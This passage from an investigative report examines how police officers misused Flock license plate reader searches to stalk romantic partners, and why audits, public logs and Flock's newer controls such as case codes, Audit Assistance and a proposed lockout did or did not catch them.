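Agency policies often sound strict, but logging searches so that they can be audited doesn't mean anyone audits them. Police in Carmel, Indiana, told WRTV that officers may run manual searches only on reasonable suspicion of a crime and that "all activity is logged and auditable."

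Researchers at New York University's Policing Project found that thirteen states require police departments to audit their officers' use of plate readers. Elsewhere, the department or the city decides whether to audit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some experts suspect many departments never review their logs.

Coty Hall, a former officer in Niceville, Florida, made the same complaint about his own department. He said that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system and that the department did not audit searches nearly enough. An internal investigation found that Hall had run 192 improper searches, some of them to track a former partner who was also an officer. He pleaded no contest to computer misuse, stalking and battery, so he has an interest in spreading the blame. His former chief said the department had audited its Flock use and found only one person out of compliance.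 The institute's database also lists Hall as caught by an internal audit, so the department reviewed its log at least once.

The most detailed evidence about a serious audit program comes from Austin, where the police department had to audit the plate readers every quarter and officers had to enter a case number for each search. The Office of the City Auditor, which reports to the city council and not to the police, then checked the first three audits, covering March to December 2024.

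The auditor judged the program generally sound but found searches with no case number and others that appeared to have no reason. Police staff reviewed officers' use of the system when they had time, with no set schedule or method. When they found a missing entry, they asked the officer or a supervisor to correct it. This makes the log more complete, but an officer with something to hide can supply a reason after a search as easily as before it.

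The city council had listed eight items for the quarterly audits to report, including the number of plates scanned, hot list matches, arrests and requests to share data. None of the eight concerned whether officers had a proper reason for their searches. The city auditor read all 286 forms that officers had filled in after stopping or trying to stop a car on a plate reader alert, and found no unjustified stop. This is good evidence that the stops were justified but little evidence about stalking, because an officer can find out where a former partner slept without pulling her over.

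The police department accepted the criticism. In late April 2025, it began requiring officers to choose a reason from a list before searching, and it promised to review search histories every quarter. The list prevents officers from entering dots or "la la la la" as a reason, but they can still choose the wrong one.

Austin was ahead of the other cities the auditor examined. The table shows what each told the auditor in early 2025.

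| City | Used Flock | Regular audit of plate reader use |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Yes | Every quarter, by the police risk management unit |
| Houston | Yes | Twice a year, by the program's managers or their designees |
| Fort Worth | Yes | Once a year, by the supervisor of the real-time crime center |
| Dallas | Yes | None |
| San Antonio | No | None |
| Minneapolis | No | Every two years, by an independent party |
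| Seattle | No | Periodically, by the city's inspector general |

None of the four Flock cities used an outside body for its regular audits. In Fort Worth, the sergeant who supervised the crime center managed the plate readers and also audited them. Houston's managers also audited their own program. According to the Institute for Justice, the Houston Chronicle found that the overwhelming majority of Houston officers' searches had little or no justification. The city's twice-yearly audits had evidently not stopped this.

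Audit reports and emails that the Alexandria Times obtained showed a similar gap between rule and practice in Alexandria, Virginia, with at least 56 apparent misuses of the city's Flock database. In most of them, the officer had broken department policy by giving no case number or no adequate explanation. The records don't show that anyone was stalking a partner, but a reviewer could not have cleared those searches.

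### Why a random check misses a stalker

A supervisor who checks the log every month can still miss an obvious stalker, depending on how the check works. The following example is invented.

In a hypothetical large department, officers run 20,000 searches in a month, about twice Norfolk's average. One officer runs 60 of them on his former wife's plate and types "investigation" each time. At the end of the month, a supervisor reads 200 randomly chosen searches, or 1% of the log.

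On average, a sample of that size contains 0.6 of the officer's 60 searches. Each of the 60 has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is roughly 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. The full set of outcomes looks like this:

| How many of the 60 the supervisor draws | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Exactly one | 33% |
| Two or more | 12% |

So the check includes at least one of the searches about 45% of the time, but a single search looks routine. The supervisor sees an officer, a plate and the word "investigation," as in many of the other 199 rows. Only a second search of the same plate would hint at a pattern, and the supervisor would still have to notice that two of the 200 rows had the same plate number.

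The supervisor would have to read about 1,500 searches every month for a roughly 95% chance of drawing two or more of the officer's 60. If the officer keeps searching for a year, there is about a 79% chance that at least one monthly sample of 200 contains two or more of his searches, but by then he has run 720. Ayala's two months of searching would probably have been over before such a check caught him.

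The supervisor can find the answer at once by grouping the same log by officer and plate and sorting the results by number of searches. All 60 searches then appear as a single line, probably near the top. Any spreadsheet program can do this with the fields already in the log. Thompson's 2,000 searches or Zahir's 2,048 would have stood out even more.

A high count in a grouped log may be legitimate, since a detective looking for a fugitive or a missing person may have good reason to search one plate dozens of times. The supervisor still has to ask the officer about the searches and check the answer, which is hard when the logged reasons are vague or case codes are missing. Both methods would probably miss a count as low as Morales's. In the invented department, a random check would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one of seven searches, and seven searches of one plate would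 not rank high in a grouped log.

Colleagues sometimes notice misuse that log reviews miss, as Brown's did in Orange City, but officials learned of his searches only when the woman complained.

### When the person searching is in charge

In Jerome County, Idaho, the lieutenant who ran the Flock system did read the log. The sheriff's office had been using Flock since March 2025, and that July the lieutenant found hundreds of searches for the same vehicle, all labeled "test." The user was Sheriff George Oppedyk, and the vehicle was his wife's.

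The lieutenant told the chief deputy, Gary Taylor, who could see why the label was wrong. Taylor told a local television station, in the account that East Idaho News published, that the office rarely ran tests. When it did, it used county vehicles on a known route, because staff can't check a camera's accuracy without knowing where the car has been. Oppedyk said he wanted to check the system's reliability before a decision on the contract.

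Idaho law requires twice-yearly audits of plate reader data to catch unauthorized use, and Taylor cited that law when he reported the searches to the state attorney general. But a chief deputy works for the sheriff. Oppedyk kept searching until mid-September 2025, by which time the total number of searches had passed 700. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, according to Taylor, Oppedyk searched for the car several times a day in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the attorney general.

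Oppedyk had also searched the cameras of the neighboring city of Twin Falls. Taylor wanted to warn the police there, but he was told to wait until the state investigation ended. He warned them on February 18, 2026, after the attorney general's office had decided not to prosecute. The Twin Falls chief, Matthew Hicks, immediately cut off Jerome County's access to his cameras. He restored it 48 hours later, once the sheriff's office had removed Oppedyk from the system, handed over its last two audits and adopted a plate reader policy that it had not previously put in place.

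The lieutenant found the searches during the review, but Oppedyk's account evidently remained usable for about seven more months. Nobody inside the office could suspend the sheriff's login and expect the decision to stand. The head of another agency, who controlled something Jerome County wanted, finally forced the change.

Other senior staff have faced similar allegations, and a subordinate who reported their logged searches would have had to accuse a superior. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief, Justin Egan, allegedly tracked his ex-wife while she was seeking a protective order against him and told other officers to track her too. His deputy chief allegedly joined in, and both men resigned, according to the Institute for Justice. In Conyers, Georgia, police fired a supervisor at the department's real-time crime center, who faces charges of using Flock to monitor her domestic partner.

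The weakness in Milwaukee was different, because a detective who helped investigate Flock misuse was later accused of it himself. Tehrangi Chapman, who worked in internal affairs, had been assigned to help investigate Ayala. A separate investigation then led prosecutors to charge Chapman with misconduct in public office and misuse of a GPS device. According to the criminal complaint, filed in July 2026, he had used Flock to surveil someone and later admitted putting a GPS tracker on that person's car. According to the institute's database, he allegedly tracked two people over one year, beginning in January 2024.

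If the dates are right, Chapman's alleged searches began more than a year before Ayala's. The department apparently did not check Chapman's search history before assigning him to the Ayala investigation, although that history was in the same system he would be examining. His case came to light only after he joined the investigation.

### Logins that hid the searcher or stayed active

A log records which account ran a search, and investigators have to assume that the account's owner was using it. In Indianapolis, police officer Matthew Binford allegedly used another officer's Flock credentials to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice. A supervisor who read the log would have seen the other officer's name and might have found no personal connection between that officer and the car's owner.

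Shared logins can also defeat the grouped count described above, because an officer who splits his searches between two accounts lowers the number under each. Grouping by plate alone avoids this, since it counts every search for a car regardless of the account used.

Prosecutors charged Binford and four other Indianapolis officers in September 2026, after the department found signs of misuse and referred the cases, according to ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026). The charges include fraud and official misconduct. News Now Warsaw's *Five Indianapolis officers face misconduct charges over use of Flock cameras* (2026) reported that the alleged searches took place before the department tightened its rules that August. The department has since moved Flock to single sign-on, so officers log in with the same account they use for other police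 systems. An officer who shares that password therefore also gives access to those systems.

Flock's license forbids users to share passwords, but officers have shared them for ordinary reasons too. A Louisville detective gave his Flock login to a federal Drug Enforcement Administration agent, and the city disciplined him for it. Anyone reading the log would have thought the detective had run the agent's searches.

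An officer can also obtain a search without using a password by asking a colleague to run it. In Hall County, Georgia, one deputy resigned after running ten unauthorized searches for a co-worker who had no access to Flock, and another resigned after asking a co-worker to look up people she knew. In such cases, the log correctly identifies who ran the search but does not show who asked for it.

Agencies have also left logins active when they had clear grounds to disable them. The mother of Zahir's child obtained a protective order after he allegedly harassed and threatened her. Between April 17 and May 6, 2026, while the order was in force, he allegedly searched for her vehicles 241 times, or about 12 times a day, according to KSL. The order did not cut off his access to Flock. His department in Shively had to disable his account, and it had not done so.

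In Akron, Ohio, officer Davon Fields could still search Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy, and again later after sexual assault allegations against him. Akron has fired him, and he is under criminal investigation for the searches. The Institute for Justice classifies his case as use outside law enforcement, not stalking, so it may not involve a partner. It is relevant here because an officer on leave has no assigned cases, so any search he makes is suspect, whatever reason he enters.

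In Oakland County, Michigan, authorities are investigating a former deputy for allegedly using Flock after leaving the sheriff's office altogether.

Closing an account is technically simple. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina says it reassigned an officer on June 22, 2026, and revoked his access to criminal intelligence systems after learning that he was under state investigation (CMPD, 2026). State agents arrested him five weeks later on a charge of illegally accessing a government computer.

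## How the searches came to light: victims, public logs and reporters

On November 22, 2026, the Institute for Justice's tally listed 92 cases in which police officers or other agency staff had allegedly used plate readers to stalk a romantic interest. Only 18 of the entries explain how the misuse came to light, and police statements and news reports explain another 12. In 17 of these 30 cases, the discovery started outside the department, with a victim, a public log or a reporter.

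| What exposed the searches | Cases | Found before April 2026 | Found since | Date unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's complaint | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Colleague | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public log | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reporter | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Internal audit | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Flock's software | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not stated | 62 | | | |

The table classifies each case by what first drew officials' attention to the searches, and some of the choices are debatable. The one case attributed to a colleague is from Jerome County, where a lieutenant noticed his sheriff's searches. The lieutenant ran the Flock system, so his discovery could also count as an audit. The institute says an investigation of Emily Pacheco, an officer in New Bedford, Massachusetts, began after her ex-girlfriend sought a protective order, but the New Bedford Light traces it to an audit that the police chief ordered on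 July 31, 2026.

The four cases attributed to software are those of Asad Zahir and three former deputies in Bibb County, Georgia. Katko, in *Shively police officer arrested after Flock audit uncovers thousands of unauthorized searches*, attributes Zahir's case to an automated audit. The deputies' sheriff credited Audit Assistance, according to Kantra (2026).

Before Flock released that software in April 2026, departments rarely found the searches themselves. Victims' complaints exposed five of the eight cases that clearly date from that period, and an internal audit exposed one. Audits and software exposed ten of the 17 cases found since. The software doesn't account for the whole change, because press coverage grew in the same months and some chiefs, including New Bedford's, ordered special audits. The figures also don't show that fewer victims are complaining, because it is unknown how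 two-thirds of the cases came to light.

Published summaries differ on how most cases came to light. The institute writes that most surfaced only after victims reported the officers. WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*, an InvestigateTV report from August 2026, reviewed more than 70 cases and found that internal audits were credited with uncovering most of them. InvestigateTV counted every kind of misuse, not just stalking, and the institute's statement fits the older cases better than the recent ones. A department that credits an audit may also have started it because someone complained. In Orange City, for example, an audit of Jarmarus Brown's account showed how many searches he had made, but his former girlfriend had reported him.

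### Marci Bakely and the police chief of Braselton

Marci Bakely, an Air Force veteran and single mother in Jefferson, Georgia, suspected that someone was tracking her long before she could prove it. She gave her account and text messages to The Washington Post, whose investigation The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran. In 2022 she met Michael Steffman, the police chief of nearby Braselton, on a dating app. She said that after a few months he became controlling, going through 13 years of her Facebook history, making her block men who had left comments and demanding access to her doorbell camera.

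Bakely and Steffman broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting her. He worked 15 miles from her home, yet when she bought groceries, saw a doctor or went on a date, he texted her about it, sometimes within minutes. Bakely put up three cameras around her home and swept the walls with a hidden-camera detector. She took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for trackers. None of this could have found the cameras recording her car, which stood beside public roads.

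In July 2024 Bakely pressed Steffman for an explanation, and he admitted using a "Flock camera," a term she didn't recognize. He told her the system "reads tags," promised never to look again and insisted he was not tracking her. She believed he had looked her up only once.

In August 2025 Bakely asked a court for a restraining order, writing that Steffman used Flock cameras to track her location. The judge called his conduct "concerning" but refused the order because she had no evidence to "support current allegations of stalking." The evidence existed in Flock's logs of every search, but Bakely could not see them, and Steffman ran the department that held them.

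The judge suggested that she complain to the local sheriff's office, which referred the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. The bureau arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of a plate reader. It said he had used the system "to harass and stalk multiple individuals." Five days before the bureau announced the arrest, the town had posted a photo celebrating his 20 years of service.

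WDRB reports that the town fired Steffman, but the institute and van Pelt, in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, both write that he resigned shortly before his arrest. He died at home in April 2026, before a trial could begin, and no court ruled on the charges. Officials said his death was a suicide.

Bakely learned the scale of the searches from Have I Been Flocked, which she heard about on the local news. Its logs listed roughly 600 searches of her plate and her teenage daughter's, sometimes dozens in a week. The searches of her own car began around July 2024 and stopped in August 2025, the month she went to court, so nearly all the searches in the released logs came after Steffman had promised never to look again.

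Van Pelt, who created the site, also examined the rest of Steffman's record and found that he had run 2,707 searches on 101 days. The searches covered only 42 different plates, an average of about 64 per plate, and he had searched one plate 411 times. He had entered only four different reasons for all these searches, one of which was "005."

In an April 2026 talk, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, mentioned a police chief in northern Georgia who had tracked a former partner. He presented the case as evidence that the safeguards worked, because investigators had used the audit logs. The logs may well have helped to build the criminal case, but Bakely started it, a year after Steffman had told her what he was using.

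### Why victims of police officers struggle to report

Bakely didn't feel safe going to the agency Steffman led. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" she asked. Adam Dodge, a former family-law attorney who founded the cyber safety training group EndTAB, told the Post that victims of police officers fear nobody will believe them and that the officer will retaliate.

Alexandria Griffith, of Leechburg, Pennsylvania, reported her husband, police officer Michael McSherry. She said she repeatedly warned his department and the district attorney's office that he had stalked and threatened her, and that both dismissed her. McSherry had texted her a screenshot of the plate search, which gave her unusually direct evidence. Within days, according to a police report, he came to her parents' home with a gun, shoved her and her 4-year-old son, and threatened to kill himself. McSherry later pleaded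 guilty to stalking and official oppression, but he disputes the report's description of that confrontation.

In the Brown, Morales and Heiar cases, the first report went to an agency other than the officer's own. Reporting to another agency avoids the officer's friends and superiors, but that agency has to be willing to investigate another department's officers.

Complaints to the officer's own agency have sometimes exposed the searches too. In Brevard County, Florida, Michael Fultz's ex-girlfriend sent the sheriff's office a formal letter on the day it honored him as Deputy of the Year. Erfan (2026), in *Florida Deputy EXPOSED For Tracking His Ex With Flock Cameras*, writes that Fultz denied using Flock to track her, but the internal investigation confirmed that he had. Fultz resigned.

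Reporting is even harder for victims who work with the officer. In Kenosha County, Wisconsin, a sheriff's deputy said a fellow deputy she had been involved with searched her plate 16 times in one day. She stayed home for a week because she was scared to see him. In Greer, South Carolina, a police corporal allegedly tracked a subordinate he had once had a relationship with. She would have had to accuse someone who outranked her, but an internal audit found the searches instead.

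Other victims may know whom they are hiding from but have no reason to suspect that a police officer is helping their abuser. The institute reports that an officer in San Jose, California, allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser. The department fired the officer, but he faced no criminal charge.

### How Have I Been Flocked works and what it can't show

The website Have I Been Flocked lets people check for searches of their plates without asking the police. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer used the site and found that he had allegedly been searching for her. The police department put the officer, Jason Rogers, on unpaid leave and filed a criminal complaint against him.

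Cris van Pelt created the site after police departments began releasing audit logs without hiding the plates. Around the start of 2026, it held records of tens of millions of searches and more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Most of the data comes from network audits. A nationwide search covers thousands of agencies, and any of them could reveal it by releasing its own audit, so an officer's searches could become public even if the officer's department released nothing. One unredacted file that 404 Media obtained held more than 700,000 searches from June 2025 alone, run by hundreds of agencies.

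Several agencies may release a record of the same search, so the site tries to merge the copies. In *Secret Searches*, van Pelt acknowledges that visitors may still see apparent duplicates or higher counts than they expect. Flock also shortened names in the logs, so an officer called Bernard Barker would appear as "B. Bar." The site compares the short forms with public employment records to suggest a full name, but Have I Been Flocked's *Name Resolution Methodology* (2025) recommends requesting records from the agency in any matter that requires certainty.

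A result shows that someone typed a plate into Flock, but not whether any camera had recorded the car. An empty result does not rule out tracking. Carscoops' *Free Tool Tells You If Someone Ran Your Plate Through Flock* points out that many agencies release no logs or redact them so heavily that they are useless, and that records can take months or years to arrive.

Repeated searches of one plate don't prove misuse. Bob Sklar, a vocal critic of the local government in North Manchester, Indiana, found 63 searches of his plate between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Several officers from the town's police and the Wabash County Sheriff's Office ran them, giving reasons that included "PATROL," "Locate" and his last name. Sklar, who has not been charged with a crime, believes officers were following him because of his activism. Both agencies told InvestigateTV that the searches were legitimate,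 and the sheriff's office said its own were for officer safety during traffic stops. The search log doesn't show who is right, because it gives no details of any stop or investigation behind a search.

Van Pelt says even Steffman's searches could have an innocent explanation, such as a long surveillance operation. He thinks 400 searches of one plate for the reason "sus" prove nothing on their own, but that someone should investigate them. Timing can add to the suspicion, so the site flags users who search around the clock and isolated searches between long gaps, which may mean that the officer was off duty. Around-the-clock use might also mean that several officers were sharing a login.

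### How reporters found officers in the logs

Reporters can look for the same patterns without a tip from a victim. The clearest sign in the log is one user repeatedly searching for the same plate. The reporter then asks the department to explain the searches, and the department can check the officer's cases and find out who owns the car.

In Georgetown, Indiana, a Washington Post reporter noticed unusual search patterns in public data, which the institute says triggered the investigation of officer Justin Craig. Craig had allegedly searched for his wife and one of her male acquaintances. He is accused of misusing Flock more than 200 times, according to KYMA's *Georgetown, Indiana police officer accused of misusing Flock more than 200 times* (2026). State police arrested him in October 2026 after an investigation, according to WBIW's *Georgetown Police Officer arrested following investigation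 into alleged misuse of Flock Camera* (2026).

Three of the five cases that reporters exposed were in Florida. Reporters at the news outlet TCPalm noticed odd patterns in audit data from Pinellas County, where deputy Karl Gwynne had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In Indian River County, a reporter's reading of public logs led to charges against Sergeant John Finnegan over hundreds of searches for someone he was in a relationship with.

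On August 7, 2026, members of the media contacted Fort Pierce police about license plate searches, according to WQCS's *Former Fort Pierce officer arrested after alleged misuse of license plate reader* (2026). The department put officer Joseph Crutchfield on leave and revoked his access to police systems the same day. Investigators counted 382 searches of his ex-girlfriend's plate between October 2025 and July 2026. He had run most of them while off duty and entered several different kinds of reasons for them.

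Detectives then checked other police databases and found more searches of the same plate that had no police purpose. Crutchfield resigned on August 18, and police arrested him on September 8 on four felony counts. The department had acted within a day on information it had already held for about nine months. The police chief, David M. Smith, admitted that the safeguards "were not sufficient."

In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a reporter's inquiry led the sheriff's office to examine deputy Nathan Rome's searches. The office fired him in August 2026 after finding that he had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. WJBO's *Thousands Of Ex-Fiancée Searches Cost JPSO Deputy His Job* (2026) describes this as alleged stalking. According to the institute, the former fiancée told investigators she had known about the unauthorized searches. That doesn't mean she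 agreed to them or that they were police work. The search logs alone can't show whether she knew about the searches or was afraid.

Reporters have also prompted cases that are not on the stalking tally. The Institute for Justice's wider database includes a deputy in Whiteside County, Illinois, whom the sheriff's office put on leave after reporters asked about hundreds of searches of the same plates. In Itasca, Illinois, police fired an officer after a news organization requested records about plate reader misuse.

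This method is best at catching officers who search obsessively. It also requires a log that shows both the user and the plate, and Flock had removed both from the shared logs before most of these stories appeared.

### What Flock removed from the shared logs

In June 2025, Flock Safety stated that every search, with its reason, stayed permanently in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras it covered. On December 9, 2025, a Flock executive emailed police customers that this would change. *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (Colwell, 2025) lists what would remain in the network audits and what would be removed.

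| Detail of the search | Network audit before the change | Network audit after the change | Officer's own agency's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching agency and date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer's name | Yes, often shortened | No | Yes |
| Plate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search reason in the officer's words | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offense type, chosen from a list | No | Yes | Yes |

The new entries also include a unique search identifier. An agency that wants to check a search can give the identifier to the agency that ran it and ask for the remaining details.

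Sources disagree about when the change took effect. Colwell gave January 31, 2026, as the target. But *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that one police agency told a records requester that Flock had removed names, plates and vehicle descriptions on December 11, 2025, two days after the email. WDRB dates the change to the summer of 2026. Flock probably removed the names and plates first, in December 2025, and the search reasons later. An entry from March 2026, reproduced in Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, has no officer name or plate but still shows the search reason "invest."

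Flock also reduced what the public sees on transparency portals, the web pages where agencies can publish their settings and searches. From October 30, 2025, agencies could leave out search reasons and case codes. In December the portals stopped showing coded user IDs, which had let readers link a series of searches to the same unnamed officer.

#### Flock's reasons

Flock told InvestigateTV that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers and had published the officers' contact information and details of active investigations. It said nearly 200 law enforcement leaders had complained. The officer's own agency still had the full record.

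The FBI's internal email *Flock Data beiing Published* (2025) similarly warns that suspects could learn from Have I Been Flocked that they were under investigation and retaliate against officers or people cooperating with them. The risk exists because a drug dealer can look up a plate on the site as easily as a stalking victim can.

Some of Flock's critics share part of this concern. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also had unredacted logs but did not publish them, to avoid exposing the people police had searched for. The ACLU of Georgia recommends exempting records with plate numbers from open-records laws but letting the public see logs of how police use the system. Under that rule, neither Bakely nor the man whose search exposed Josue Ayala in Milwaukee could have looked up their plates on a public website.

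#### The critics' reply

Critics mainly object that Flock hid the details from police as well as from the public. 404 Media noted that Flock withheld names and plates from the departments whose cameras officers were searching. Van Pelt argues that this stops other agencies from spotting suspicious searches. Flock could instead have blacked out plates only in the copies that agencies release.

He is right in principle, but few agencies seem to have used their network audits that way. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, van Pelt himself estimates that a town reviewing its nationwide log would have to check around 150,000 searches a week. He had not heard of one department calling another to question a vague reason for a search. The change therefore ended little oversight that police were carrying out, but victims and reporters lost much more because they had been reading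 the logs.

Flock also tried to get the site taken down through a company called Cyble, which sent requests to two of the site's web hosts claiming that it violated intellectual property rights and posed a threat to officers. One host, Cloudflare, refused because it found "insufficient evidence of a violation." An EFF attorney called the requests "bogus," since the data came from public agencies, not Flock.

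Langley told the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, in an email that activists were using public records as a weapon in a "coordinated attack" on Flock and the police. The chief, Jim Williams, replied that residents were asking questions and getting answers from their officials, which he called "democracy in action." Staunton canceled its Flock contract days later.

### What victims and reporters can still find

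The fullest record is now the audit log of the officer's own agency, which still contains names, plates, search reasons and case codes. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* explains how to request it under state open-records laws. But the requester must know which agency the officer works for, and that agency initially decides what to release, so Bakely would have had to send her request to Steffman's department.

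Agencies often resist releasing records. In a September 2025 guide, Flock suggests that they consider whether to redact plates, search reasons and case codes, and whether to charge a fee in advance. When Sklar asked for records, the Wabash County Sheriff's Office said all its Flock data was exempt under Indiana law. InvestigateTV could confirm the searches of his plate only through logs from agencies in other states. Those logs no longer show the plate for searches made since the change.

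Requesters can also ask for event logs, which record changes to an agency's Flock account, including additions to hot lists. These logs matter because an officer who relies on hot list alerts may leave few entries in the search log. Not every agency can export event logs.

More than 1,500 agencies had published a transparency portal by August 2026, according to Langley. A typical entry now shows an identifier, a time, a number and perhaps a word such as "invest," with asterisks in place of the user. Victims can't find their plates there, and reporters can't tell whether ten searches came from one officer or several.

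Network audits that agencies released before the change remain on Have I Been Flocked, so people can still uncover older searches. Finding newer cases depends more on agencies releasing or checking their own logs, though targets still find some searches themselves. On December 1, 2026, The Indianapolis Focal's *Indiana State Trooper Arrested After Ex-Husband Finds His License Plate* (2026) reported that trooper Hunter McCord faced charges of fraud and official misconduct after her ex-husband discovered his plate among her searches.

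## Automatic detection and the controls Flock made compulsory

For most of Flock's history, its main safeguard against misuse was the audit log, which helped only if someone read it. In 2025 the company began adding controls that take effect before a search or soon after it. The two most relevant to stalking, case codes and Audit Assistance, were optional at first. On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that every police agency would have to adopt both by the end of the year.

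| When | Control | What it does | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Audit log | Records each search | Everyone |
| July 2025 | Case code | Ties a search to a police case | Agencies that choose to |
| December 2025 | Offense type | Makes the officer pick a type of crime from a list | Everyone |
| April 2026 | Audit Assistance | Flags unusual search patterns | Agencies that choose to |
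| August 2026 | Multi-factor authentication | Asks for a second proof of identity at login | Everyone |
| By the end of 2026 | Case codes and Audit Assistance | As above | Every police agency |
| No date announced | Proactive lockout | Suspends a user after abnormal searches | Every police agency |

In June 2025, while responding to criticism of how out-of-state police had searched Illinois cameras, Flock Safety (2025) promised case codes and automatic alerts, which it expected to deliver by the end of the year. The case code option arrived within weeks, but the alerts did not arrive until April 16, 2026. Skylar Thompson, the Indiana deputy accused of searching his girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times, allegedly began on December 31, 2025, the date by which Flock had expected to deliver the alerts.

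Since December 2025, officers have had to select at least one offense type before any search, according to *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025). An officer who selects "Other" must also type a reason. For every other choice, the typed reason became optional unless the agency chose to keep requiring it. This ended entries consisting only of dots, but it also left reviewers at some agencies with less to read than before.

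Flock made its August announcement about a week after The Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions over plate reader misuse, not all of it stalking. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told the Post that the company had not made the optional features compulsory earlier because it expected local officials to require them. "And they haven't," he said (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story, *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*). Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but saw no reason why Flock had not built the system that way from the beginning.

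### How Audit Assistance works

Audit Assistance runs inside Flock's platform at no extra cost. It continuously monitors searches and shows administrators patterns that differ from the agency's typical usage, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), which reproduces a company release. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, tested the tool before its general release.

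Flock has named only a few of the patterns that trigger an alert. It told the Post that the tool looks for repeated searches of a single plate and for bursts of searches in the middle of the night. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) gives another example, an officer who searches the same plate under several case numbers. All three patterns are more consistent with stalking than with routine police work.

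They can also fit good police work, such as a detective's all-night search for a missing teenager or the hunt for a car thief wanted in several cases, so the software passes them to a person.

That person is the agency's administrator or a member of its command staff. The log shows them who ran the search, when, and for which plate, along with the case if the officer gave one. They then have to find out whether the search had a police purpose, which usually means opening the case file, checking who owns the car and asking the officer. The April release described the tool as "enabling" administrators to review, document and address concerns, but did not require them to do so.

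Because the tool compares activity with an agency's typical usage, it may miss some misuse in departments where misuse is common, as one former officer in Niceville, Florida, said it was in his. Outsiders can't tell whether the tool corrects for this, because Flock keeps the criteria secret. Company officials told the Post that publishing them would help bad actors avoid detection.

That is a reasonable ground for not printing the criteria in a newspaper, but a weaker one for keeping them from an independent tester who agrees to confidentiality. By contrast, *Search Anomalies and Account Sharing* publicly explains the anomaly score used by Have I Been Flocked, the website of released search logs. The score measures how far a search departs from that user's normal working hours, search volume and geographic reach. Because the method is public, both readers and the officers being scored can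 judge its weaknesses.

### What a case code proves

A case code leads an administrator to a particular report, which either mentions the car or doesn't.

Langley described the results from agencies that had tried the optional requirement as "promising" but gave no figures. Under the compulsory version, officers will have to enter a code from their agency's records management system before the search runs, according to the Associated Press report *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

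Officers can bypass the requirement in an emergency. That exception is hard to avoid because police may not have a case number in the first minutes of a kidnapping. Flock will flag every emergency search for an administrator to review, but only after the officer has seen the results. The review can expose a false emergency, but too late to protect the person whose car the officer looked up.

It remains unclear whether the software will check that a code belongs to a real case. Southworth (2026), in *Sarasota Police Officer Arrested For Misuse of Controversial Surveillance System*, put that question to the city of Sarasota, Florida, which referred it to the police. The police did not answer. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* also found that the announcement did not explain how Flock would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

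Even a real code wouldn't prove that a search was legitimate, because an officer could attach it to an unrelated search. To catch that, someone has to compare the plate with the case file. The pattern Kantra describes suggests that Flock's software compares codes across searches, which is useful but isn't the same as comparing them with case files.

In June 2025, Flock introduced a filter that withheld Illinois camera data when an officer's stated reason for a search showed a purpose that Illinois law forbids. According to the ACLU (2026), officers quickly found that the filter accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe." The ACLU also objects that the later list of offense types only gives officers acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not they are true. It therefore calls compulsory case codes a repeat of a measure that has already failed.

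This goes a little too far, because a case number, unlike "hehehe", refers to a file that a supervisor can open, though it helps only if supervisors do so. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, said supervisors should check officers' justifications against actual case records and hold audits at random times. He also advised them to look for plates belonging to officers' spouses, former partners and relatives. None of the patterns Flock has named uses this kind of information, but a police department may already have some of it in its personnel files.

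### What a lockout would change

An alert alone does not stop an officer from searching. In Jerome County, Idaho, a lieutenant discovered in July 2025 that the sheriff had been searching for his own wife's car, and the sheriff kept searching until September. Proactive lockout would automatically suspend a user whose activity meets Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior, and would restore access only after an administrator had reviewed the searches. If the administrator left the alert unread, the officer would still be locked out and would soon ask why.

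Sources differ on how firm this plan is. Langley announced that Flock "will institute" the lockout, and WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, a CNN report, also treats it as settled. The Post reported the same day that it was one of several changes Flock was still considering. The announcement sets a year-end deadline for case codes and Audit Assistance but none for the lockout, so the lockout may well come later.

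Both the alert and the lockout depend on the administrator. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and several of the officers accused of stalking were chiefs. Langley told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would press for regular audits or for supervision by an outside police agency. Either measure would deal with the problem, but Flock has not required either one.

### What the tool has found

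Most published results come from Georgia, where Flock is based. In July 2026, police departments across the state were auditing their Flock use after the tool's release, and several announced arrests, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *More Georgia officers arrested for Flock camera misuse, officials say* (2026).

#### Albany
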